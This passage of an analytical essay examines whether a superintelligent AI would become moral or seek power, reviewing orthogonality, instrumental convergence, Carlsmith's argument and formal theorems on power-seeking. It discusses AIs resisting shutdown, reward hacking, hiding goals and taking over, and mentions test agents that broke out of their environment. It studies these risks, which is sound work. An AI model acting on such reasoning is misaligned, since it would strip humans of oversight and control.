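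Humans do seem to revise their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is unconvincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. His other suggestion, that goals and intelligence may be more closely connected in humans than in machines, is better. But it supports only the claim that an immoral superintelligence is possible, and Railton's hypothesis was about what is likely.

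Dung says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that certain abilities require certain final goals. Railton's hypothesis could meet this test if being sensitive to other people's pain includes caring about it. Dung treats moral ability as separate from moral concern, but Railton questions whether the two can develop separately. The evidence from psychopaths does not settle the matter, because an engineer might find a way to give a machine, without that concern, abilities that humans can acquire only by caring about each other.

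The other argument, which Dung takes from earlier work by Häggström, relies on motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least a minimal motivation to act on it. If there are moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would presumably know them too. If internalism is also true, it would then necessarily have some motivation to act on them.

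A minimal motivation may not be enough, since a stronger desire could override it. Many internalists also think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Without relying on these replies, Dung assumes the strong version of internalism, on which every sincere moral judgement motivates, and argues that it would still not protect us.

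His argument is about amoralists, such as an imagined professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice about right and wrong but is completely indifferent to it. Strong internalists usually accept that someone like this could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. When the professor says "wrong", he might just mean what other people call wrong.

So internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it has no effect on the professor's behaviour. If we decided that nobody really makes a promise unless they intend to keep it, there would be as many liars as before, but we would have to stop calling what they say promises. Likewise, if a superintelligence says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung writes "is not comforting".

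An opponent could answer that such a machine has failed to learn the moral truth, so it isn't superintelligent about everything. But if nobody can sincerely judge that killing is wrong without caring about it, then a machine that doesn't care can't reach that judgement, and it is unclear why more intelligence would make it care. Internalism therefore makes it easier to defend the premise that a superintelligence would act on the moral truth it discovers, but harder to defend the premise that it would discover it.

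Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, takes the opposite approach and treats any failure to act on ethical knowledge as a lack of intelligence. He compares it to a smoker who knows that cigarettes may kill her but smokes anyway, and he thinks a more intelligent system would not have this fault. But the smoker is failing by her own standards, because she wants to live, whereas a paperclip maximiser that kills people is still pursuing its own goal.

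Morari also argues that an intelligent machine would understand how much it depended on its surroundings and would therefore protect them. He adds that it could never do without them, because nobody can predict processes such as the weather without letting them run. But a machine could depend on an unpredictable world without depending on humans. If it protected humans only because they were useful, it might stop once it had a better substitute, just as a fruit farmer might stop looking after bees if he had a machine that pollinated his trees better.

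### Goals in trained systems

Dung also gives positive reasons, drawn from reinforcement learning, for thinking that intelligence and goals are independent in machines. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, which is a rule for scoring what a system does, and the system learns to get high scores. Dung says that a system can learn to excel at maximising almost any reward function, with exceptions such as when rewards are too rare. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to maximise something as simple as a video game score. Commercial language models also go through reinforcement learning after they have learned from text.

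Some game-playing systems have found ways to score points without playing properly, for example by going round in circles indefinitely. Such a system can be better than any human at scoring points while doing nothing useful. Dung takes this as evidence that the reward, rather than the system's skill, determines its goal.

He qualifies this claim. A superintelligence would have to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems, and nobody knows whether many different reward functions could teach it to do so. If only a few could, great ability would limit the possible goals after all. He also notes that systems trained in other ways may not have goals in the same sense.

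A system that goes round in circles may be pursuing points, or it may have learned a habit of turning left that happened to earn them. Dung defines a goal modestly, as a pattern in behaviour, so he need not decide between these explanations. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about what the system would do if the engineers moved the points. Dung's examples are good evidence that skill can serve a worthless goal in a narrow setting, but they do not show that engineers could give a superintelligence any goal they chose.

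### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, which runs an index of philosophical work, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Its *Survey Results* includes their answers on moral realism and on internalism. Externalism, the rival to internalism, is the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved at all.

| Question as worded | Accept or lean towards | Respondents |
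|---|---|---|
| "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" | Realism 62.07%, anti-realism 26.12% | 1,719 |
| "Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?" | Internalism 41.01%, externalism 39.33% | 1,429 |

These figures leave out people who skipped a question or said they did not know enough about it. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* reports that another 11.69% were undecided and 6.30% found the question too unclear to answer. Dung reports that among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65.35% favoured realism, while 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% favoured externalism.

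The survey shows that the first premise is respectable and that experts are split over internalism, but a majority of philosophers could be wrong about either. "Realism" also covers several views. If moral truths are facts about what helps humans to flourish, a machine could know them all and have no reason to act on them, just as a doctor can know what helps bacteria to flourish and have no reason to help them.

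### How the premises combine

The argument for convergence needs every premise, so its conclusion can be much less likely than any of them. As an illustration, suppose that each of the four has a 60% chance of being true and that they are independent of each other. The chance that all four are true is then

$$0.6^4 = 0.1296$$

or about 13%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, someone would need to be about 97% sure of each premise.

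Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the premises are probably not independent. Dung remarks that moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, which would lower the chance that realism and internalism are both true. Other connections could raise it. If all we know is that each premise has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be from 0 to 60%. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) identifies three premises behind the claim that any highly intelligent agent would be moral, and calls it folly to bet humanity's future on all of them.

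The 13% covers only one way a superintelligence might come to behave well. Engineers might also succeed in training it to be kind, it might absorb decent values from human writing, or people might keep the ability to correct it. Bostrom points out that a machine could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

Engineers could also try to give a machine the goal of doing whatever is right. Forethought distinguishes this from wanting some particular thing that happens to be right. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes this is the best thing she could do. If she learns that something else would be better, she will change her plans if her goal is to do what is best, but not if she wants only to help the poor. A machine with the goal of doing what is right would want to act on any moral truth it found, even if internalism were false.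 If the engineers succeeded, the illustration would have only three uncertain premises, and the chance would rise to about 22%. But such a machine would be good for humans only if the truth it found was good for them.

### Whether moral truth would protect humans

Utilitarianism is the theory that we should bring about as much happiness as possible. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* suggests that a very powerful utilitarian machine, even though it would want us to be happy, might decide that we use too much space and energy, and replace us with AIs that produce more pleasure. It might do so if, for example, the resources needed to support one happy person could run a thousand equally happy digital minds. If utilitarianism were true, the machine's decision might even be correct.

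According to the paper, a machine that followed Kant's ethics would be less dangerous because it would have a duty not to kill us or lie to us, but it would not necessarily care whether our lives went well.

Oxford University Press's post considers a worse possibility, that machines trying to understand the universe might discover some higher purpose in which humans do not matter, and reluctantly set us aside to pursue it. The post also suggests that efforts to make machines friendly could backfire. To help us reliably, a machine would need to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and Kantians hold that the values of rational agents converge. A simpler machine might keep whatever goal it started with.

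Dung accepts that a moral superintelligence might cause our extinction if our extinction were morally good, and says that in that case we probably ought not to resist. This may be right about what we ought to do, but it doesn't make the prediction more reassuring. Someone who asks whether a superintelligence would leave humans in charge of their own future wants to know what would happen, and on this view it would leave them in charge only if that were best, which it may not be.

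Humans could lose control even if the moral truth gave great weight to their lives. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that people will probably fight a nuclear war within a century. If preventing deaths matters most, the machine might permanently disarm every government. If people have a right to govern themselves even when they govern badly, it might only warn them and offer to help. Philosophers disagree about which of these views is right, and a machine that knew the answer might not choose the option that left humans in control.

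## Whether most goals would lead a capable system to seek power

A machine that wanted to end suffering and a machine that wanted paperclips could both have reason to take control of the world, because control would help with either aim. If the same is true of most goals, we could predict that a superintelligence would probably have reason to take control, even without knowing what it valued. This prediction relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful.

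Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) lists several "drives", by which he means tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, who later gave instrumental convergence its name, thinks the word "drive" misleadingly suggests an inner urge. People usually fill in their tax returns because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

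### Five means to almost any end

Bostrom's list begins with survival, which the chess robot needs to keep winning games. Software, however, can survive even if a particular machine stops running. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another keeps pursuing the same goal.

An agent also has a reason to protect the goal itself, which is why Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. But an agent may sometimes have a reason to change its goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions an agent that acquires a taste for revenge and lets its rivals know, to deter attacks. An agent might also make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. People also knowingly let their values change, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

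Greater intelligence helps an agent choose better plans. Omohundro points out that if a system improves how it learns, it benefits from then on. He doubts that engineers could prevent such changes by denying a system access to its own code, because it would treat the restriction as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to make the changes. But intelligence also has drawbacks. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers might also see little point in becoming an expert itself.

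Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, but whether a technology is better depends on whose goals we consider. Mechanical looms made cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose machines that would make their skills obsolete. Even a world government without rivals might decide not to develop a weapon that rebels could use against it.

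The last item, resources, matters most for human safety because people need many of the same ones. Space, matter and energy can serve almost any goal that involves building or computing something. Even a machine with a modest goal might keep using more of them. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using more resources has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

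If each check used a fixed amount of resources, the AI would stop once another check was worth less than the resources it required. Bostrom expects a machine that can build self-copying spacecraft to acquire resources with very little effort, since it would need only one successful launch. An agent without such technology, or one whose rivals had already claimed everything within reach, might not find expansion worthwhile.

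Some goals would discourage an agent from seeking power. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Companies are unlikely to want an AI with either goal, so these exceptions offer little reassurance.

A more serious doubt is whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals so consistently. Omohundro thinks they will, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and is open to exploitation, so a system that can improve itself will try to remove the inconsistencies. But Bostrom notes that an agent may lose little by keeping some of them if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it. Advanced systems could therefore remain much less consistent than a paperclip maximiser.

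### The robot that fetches coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that we expect intelligent machines to want power because of our own evolutionary history. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence was key to social dominance and reproductive success. But Zador and LeCun think intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, machines need not have a survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them.

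When LeCun shared the article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with an example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even though Russell gave it no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

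Suppose the coffee is worth 100 and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off first. Pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward from 99 to 100. If pressing it also reduced the reward by 2, for example because other people might come to investigate, the robot would do better to leave the human alone. Russell's conclusion therefore depends on the button carrying little or no penalty.

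Zador objected that a robot would risk retaliation if it attacked people. If it were too powerful to worry about that, he said, it could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador's point is a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but a robot with a force field would still have escaped human control.

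LeCun also argued that the robot no longer has a reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could change the goal when problems appeared. If that failed, they could build a second machine just to neutralise the first.

The answer about coffee is right, but many useful jobs, such as running a company, have no obvious end. A second machine might help, but people would have to choose its goals well too, or they could end up with two dangerous machines.

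LeCun also mentioned that Facebook once set its software to maximise clicks and later stopped. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong goal. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, because the company noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Both were right about Facebook, but its software did nothing to prevent the company from changing its goal. A more capable system might resist such a change if it predicted that its current goal would then go unfulfilled.

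*Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, calls the whole exchange confused. It argues that the participants should have asked how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, given the machine's surroundings and what people believe about its goal. This is a better question than whether machines have urges, and mathematicians can try to answer it.

LeCun and his opponents do not seem to disagree much about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to analyse the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence forever. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become capable and whether people could recover from failures. The language models had to fill in premises the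 speakers left unstated, so the details of the comparison are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the most widely discussed argument that AI systems seeking power could cause a catastrophe. An aligned system, roughly, is one whose goals don't lead it to behave in ways that people did not intend. Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

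1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until all of humanity is disempowered.
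6. That will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he described as a rough, subjective estimate. He assessed the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so the six probabilities can be multiplied. If they were all equal, each would be about 61%.

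A person can accept instrumental convergence and still reject the argument. For example, anyone who would welcome a worthy successor to humanity could accept the first five premises and reject the last. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and argues that in many of them it might fall well short of a catastrophe.

### Wanting money and robbing a bank

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the third and fourth premises, which people usually defend by appealing to instrumental convergence. He thinks three claims need separating:

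- Power would improve the chances of achieving many different goals.
- Many different intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many of them would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves directly from the claim that certain means are useful to the claim that many agents would pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people don't find the idea of ruling the world appealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

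This shows that an agent won't necessarily seize power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad holds back because he has other values, which a paperclip maximiser lacks. We therefore need to know what else an AI would care about, and we can't infer that from the orthogonality thesis.

Carlsmith could reply that his fourth premise is only about some misaligned systems, not a wide range of agents. Even if most AI systems had scruples, one without them could still be dangerous. But that system would have to overcome humans, and perhaps all the other AI systems too, so this reply makes his argument depend more on his fifth premise.

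Another reply is that an AI with ordinary scruples could take control through many small steps, each of which looked reasonable. Similarly, people who would never steal sometimes work for companies that slowly poison a river, because no single day's work seems terrible. Scruples would prevent this only if the AI considered where the steps were leading.

### Mistaken goals

No sensible engineer would deliberately build a machine with no scruples, but one might do so by mistake. Thorstad discusses several ways this could happen. Engineers might reward the wrong thing. One AI agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. A system might also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.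 Engineers might not notice such mistakes, especially if a capable system had a reason to hide its goals.

Thorstad accepts that mistakes like these happen but doubts they would be large enough to threaten humanity. If an AI valued green tea slightly too much, its goals would be imperfect but probably harmless. He describes two much more serious faults. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

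The green tea example works if more tea eventually stops mattering to the AI. If every extra cup matters as much as the last, an AI that values tea only slightly too much could still put it ahead of almost anything else, provided it could make enough. So the danger of a mistaken goal can depend less on the size of the mistake than on whether the AI eventually stops valuing more of what it wants.

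Carlsmith also means a narrower kind of misalignment than Thorstad's tea example suggests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces a fuller version of his third premise, which is about systems that would seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their goals. A harmless enthusiasm for tea would not count. But Carlsmith needs evidence that the dangerous kind of misalignment is hard to avoid, and the examples with tomatoes and keys provide only a little.

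Thorstad thinks that language models are especially unlikely to make such terrible mistakes, because they understand moral reasons. In one of Russell's examples, an AI with the goal of curing cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad also argues that systems make fewer mistakes of this kind as they learn from more varied situations.

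GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood why the plan was monstrous, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, since Dung's indifferent professor of moral philosophy could give the same answer. How AI systems behave is better evidence, and in 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems. But Thorstad's point still counts against the older picture of a machine that wrecks the world because it takes an instruction too literally. A system that understands what people meant would have to go wrong in some other way, for example by not caring.

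### How much concern would be enough

Thorstad's bank example suggests that concern for other people can keep an agent from seizing power. To see how strong this concern would have to be, suppose that seizing power would gain an AI 10, measured by its own goals, and that a failed attempt would cost it 4. If it succeeds, it also counts a loss of L for what this does to humans. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, the AI will try only if

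$$p(10 - L) - 4(1 - p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad L < 10 - \frac{4(1-p)}{p}$$

At a 50% chance of success, the AI will try to take over only if L is below 6. At 95%, it will try only if L is below about 9.8. An AI with an L of 8 would therefore leave humans in control at 50% but, with no change in its values, try to take over once its chances rose above two in three. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates only because this serves its goals would take "a sinister turn" once it expected to do better by destroying us.

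So the more capable an AI is, the more concern for humans it must have to be restrained, though in this example the amount needed never rises above 10. If L is 10 or more, the AI will not try even if it is certain to succeed, because success would not be worth having. Most people probably feel the same way about ruling the world.

Of Thorstad's two faults, catastrophic underweighting makes L too small in the calculation, and rapid swamping makes the gain too large. If the AI had a 95% chance of gaining 1,000 instead of 10, L would have to be about 999.8 to stop it.

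The AI must also care about humans in the right way. If it cared about their health and happiness but not their freedom, and thought they would be better off under its control, it would count a takeover's effect on humans as an extra gain, so L would be negative. With an L of −5, it would need a chance of success of just over 21% to attempt a takeover, whereas an AI that cared nothing about humans would need about 29%.

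The model doesn't cover agents that refuse to treat some actions as options. A person who would never betray a friend doesn't calculate what they would gain from it. If engineers could build an AI that ruled out taking over in the same way, the size of the gain would not affect its decision, although the engineers would still have to specify what counts as taking over.

### Trade and the cost of conflict

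The calculation so far omits anything the AI might gain by leaving humans in charge. People could offer it things it wanted, such as electricity, repairs or help with its projects. Suppose this cooperation would be worth 3 to the AI. It would then seize power only if it expected to gain more than 3 by doing so.

| Chance of success | With nothing to gain from cooperation, it tries if L is below | With cooperation worth 3, it tries if L is below |
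|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 9 | 5.25 |
| 95% | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 10.0 | 6.9 |

At a 50% chance of success, trade would be enough to restrain an AI that cared nothing about humans. At 95%, trade would not be enough by itself, but it would substantially reduce how much the AI would need to care about humans to be restrained.

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Morris (2025) makes a much stronger claim for cooperation. She expects advanced AI to protect its independence and keep itself running, and thinks humans will fail to contain it. But she argues that we see life as a struggle because we have to eat other living things. An AI doesn't have to, so she thinks it would probably see that negotiation and coexistence work better in the long run. She cites cases in nature where organisms gave up dominance for stable partnerships.

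Morris calls her framework speculative, and it probably underestimates how much machines and people could compete for the same resources. An AI doesn't eat, but it needs power, metal and land, and a data centre can't occupy the same ground as a wheat field. Partnerships in nature tend to last because each partner provides something the other needs, but a superintelligence might eventually need nothing from us.

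The economic argument from comparative advantage is more hopeful. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But this shows only that trade is better than no dealings, not that it is better than theft. Suppose a farmer would pay an AI $5 a year for advice about a field, while the AI could earn $100 a year by covering the field with solar panels. If the AI can take the field safely and doesn't care about the farmer, the gains from trade won't protect him.

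People could also try to make conflict worse for the AI. Suppose it would lose 40 instead of 4 if an attempt to take over failed. At a 95% chance of success, it would then try only if L were below about 7.9, instead of 9.8. At 99%, the limit would rise to about 9.6, because failure would be so unlikely. Damage the AI would suffer even if it won is a better deterrent. If a war would destroy the power stations it needs, victory would be worth less to it however certain it was to win.

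Other AI systems would also make conflict riskier. Bostrom says that an agent's reasons to acquire resources become much more complicated when it may have rivals of similar power, in ways we don't fully understand. AI systems that could show each other their goals might make reliable agreements and avoid fighting. Humans would benefit if some of those systems cared about them and could bargain on their behalf. Otherwise, the systems might agree among themselves on how to divide what belonged to humans.

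Thorstad cites another reason for restraint, from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An AI that wanted to keep its options open might avoid disempowering humans, because doing so could leave it with fewer agents to interact with. This is a stronger reason not to kill everyone than to leave people in charge, since the AI could keep many ways of interacting with people without letting them decide anything important.

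An AI could even gain control through trade, without attacking anyone. People might let it run power stations, then banks, then courts, because it did each job better and more cheaply than they could. Each decision might benefit them. But if they forgot how to do the work themselves, they could no longer switch the AI off without losing these services.

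## What mathematical results about power-seeking prove

Suppose an AI has two options. The first leads to a single outcome, such as being switched off. The second lets it later choose any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the AI takes the second option three times in four. If the second option led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the AI would take it 99 times in 100.

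Now suppose training makes being switched off the AI's favourite outcome nine times in ten. The AI then takes the first option nine times in ten, whether the second leads to three outcomes or 99. Counting outcomes predicts the AI's choice only if we have no better information about what it prefers.

Several theorems extend the first calculation to much more complicated choices. How much we can learn from them about real AI systems depends largely on whether those systems are closer to the first case or the second.

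### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known of these theorems. It concerns Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent making choices over time. The agent is always in some state, such as a position in a maze, and its next state depends only on its present state, the action it takes and sometimes chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, from hardly at all near 0 to almost as much as immediate ones near 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues use agents with optimal policies to represent highly intelligent ones.

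They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they work out how well an optimal agent starting there could do under each of many reward functions, and then take the average:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the most reward the agent can expect from state s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

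Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and that the agent is very patient. A state it can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the agent will choose the higher reward, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the power is 3/4, and with 99 it is 0.99.

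The theorem is about what "most" reward functions favour, and "most" has an unusual meaning here. Most reward functions favour an option if, for every reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states favour that option as favour the alternative. For example, if the four outcomes at the start of this section have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, they can be arranged in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the highest reward goes to one of the three outcomes that the second option offers.

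The theorem also requires a symmetry in which the larger option contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that swapping the names of some states turns everything the agent could do after the smaller option into something it could do after the larger. Swapping "switched off" with one of the three other outcomes does this. If a reward function favours the smaller option, swapping its rewards in the same way produces one that favours the larger. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger option as favour the smaller.

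Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time. The route such an agent takes doesn't affect that average, so only the places where it could end up need to match. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore give an agent reason not to die straight away, although hardly any resemble the usual score.

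Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

The theorem guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger option as favor the smaller one. The ratio is three to one in the example, but elsewhere the margin could be tiny. Turner and colleagues suspect that margins are larger in more complex environments, but leave the question open. They also point out that people may be more likely to choose some reward functions than others, because designers usually try to specify a good one.

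Even when one option gives more power, most goals may favour another. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only one time in three. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses the same example to show that being optimal does not by definition mean seeking power. Similarly, if a motorway leads to three towns and a side road is a quicker way to two of them, a driver equally likely to want each town will take the side road two times in three.

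This definition of power also counts policies that an agent could never find. For example, one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't mean you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the policies it knows, so that its power grows as it learns.

### Agents that are trained and make mistakes

Trained systems rarely act optimally, but mistakes alone need not change the result. Suppose the AI with four possible outcomes gets its favourite only 70% of the time and otherwise ends up with one of the four at random. It will still take the second option 75% of the time, because the random outcomes, like the favourites, fall under that option three times out of four.

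Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*. They call a decision-making process retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward in training, would direct it towards different outcomes. Roughly, if such changes can direct an agent to more outcomes through one option than through another, the agent will take the first option under most settings, even if it makes poor decisions. A program that never moves is not retargetable, because no change of reward would make it move.

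This is an advance because it removes the assumption that agents are optimal. But the result is still about most settings, and engineers do not choose settings at random.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) take some account of the effects of training. They consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it has learned one of them. For example, a cleaning robot's training might show that it values clean kitchens, but not what it would value in a warehouse. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent facing a choice about shutdown in a new situation will probably avoid being shut down.

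The result allows training to rule out some goals, but it assumes that training gives no information about which of the remaining goals the agent has. If a robot that learns to accept shutdown in kitchens usually accepts it in warehouses too, its behaviour will be closer to the case in which training makes shutdown the favourite nine times in ten. Whether lessons carry over in this way depends on how AI systems learn, so we can't determine it from a theorem about counting goals.

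### What random desires favour

The philosopher Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines what can be inferred about an agent without any information about its desires. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. He assumes these numbers have the same average, are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and are independent of each other.

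If Sia has only one decision to make, these assumptions make Sia equally likely to prefer either of two options. Suppose the second option at the start of this section picked one of its three outcomes by chance instead of letting Sia choose. Sia would then be just as likely to prefer it as the first option. Gallow proves that this holds for any single decision, however complicated. So the number of possible outcomes matters only if Sia can choose among them later.

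With three or more options, he does find a bias, towards leaving less to chance. He measures how little an act A leaves to chance by adding up the squares of the probabilities it gives to different worlds W and taking the square root:

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

An act with a guaranteed outcome scores 1, a coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71, and an equal chance of four outcomes scores 0.5. If Sia's desire for each world follows the same bell curve, she is more likely to choose acts with higher scores. A gamble averages good outcomes with bad ones, so it is less likely to be either the best or the worst of several options. The bias can be mild. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

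Sia is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for 26 days. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she waits on the first day is 25 in 26. Gallow shows that this bias appears whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or predicts what she will want at each stage.

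The third bias he identifies is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she will certainly choose outcome a if she changes them, but can choose a or b if she keeps them. She then compares one possibility (changing her desires and choosing a) with the better of two others (keeping them and choosing a, or keeping them and choosing b). If how much she likes each of the three is drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

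This supports one item on Bostrom's list of useful means, but only as a tendency in simple decisions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims can be true, because an agent could often have reason to keep its desires even if letting them change would not always be irrational.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. If Sia's only desire is to bring you some milk as soon as possible, making herself cleverer first would only delay that. Improving her mind might also leave more to chance, because she can't be sure what she would choose afterwards.

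Most surprisingly, a bias towards possible future choices can lead an agent to risk its life, even though a dead agent has no more choices. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start, she will probably play.

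This example works because playing roulette is the only way for Sia to get more choices. When shutdown ends all her choices and staying on preserves them, the same bias makes her more likely to stay on. So Gallow's results are consistent with the opening calculation, but they show that it doesn't apply to every decision about survival.

He also warns that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will choose either. Similarly, even if Sia were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might be very unlikely to do either.

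### Power as a wider range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to state more generally what is right about instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues assume that agents collect rewards as they move between states. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and each path ends in a final outcome. An agent's goals are the values it puts on these outcomes.

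At any point in the tree, the agent can choose among plans for its remaining choices. Each plan gives every final outcome some probability, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery. Tarsney thinks of an agent as more powerful when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

He represents ignorance about an agent's goals with three assumptions: we have no reason to expect one outcome to be worth more to the agent than another, we cannot rule out any pattern of values, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value. A kind of power can then be a convergent goal in one of three senses, depending on how such an agent chooses between two options when one offers more of that power.

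- Weak convergence: it is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other.
- Strict convergence: it is more likely to choose the more powerful option.
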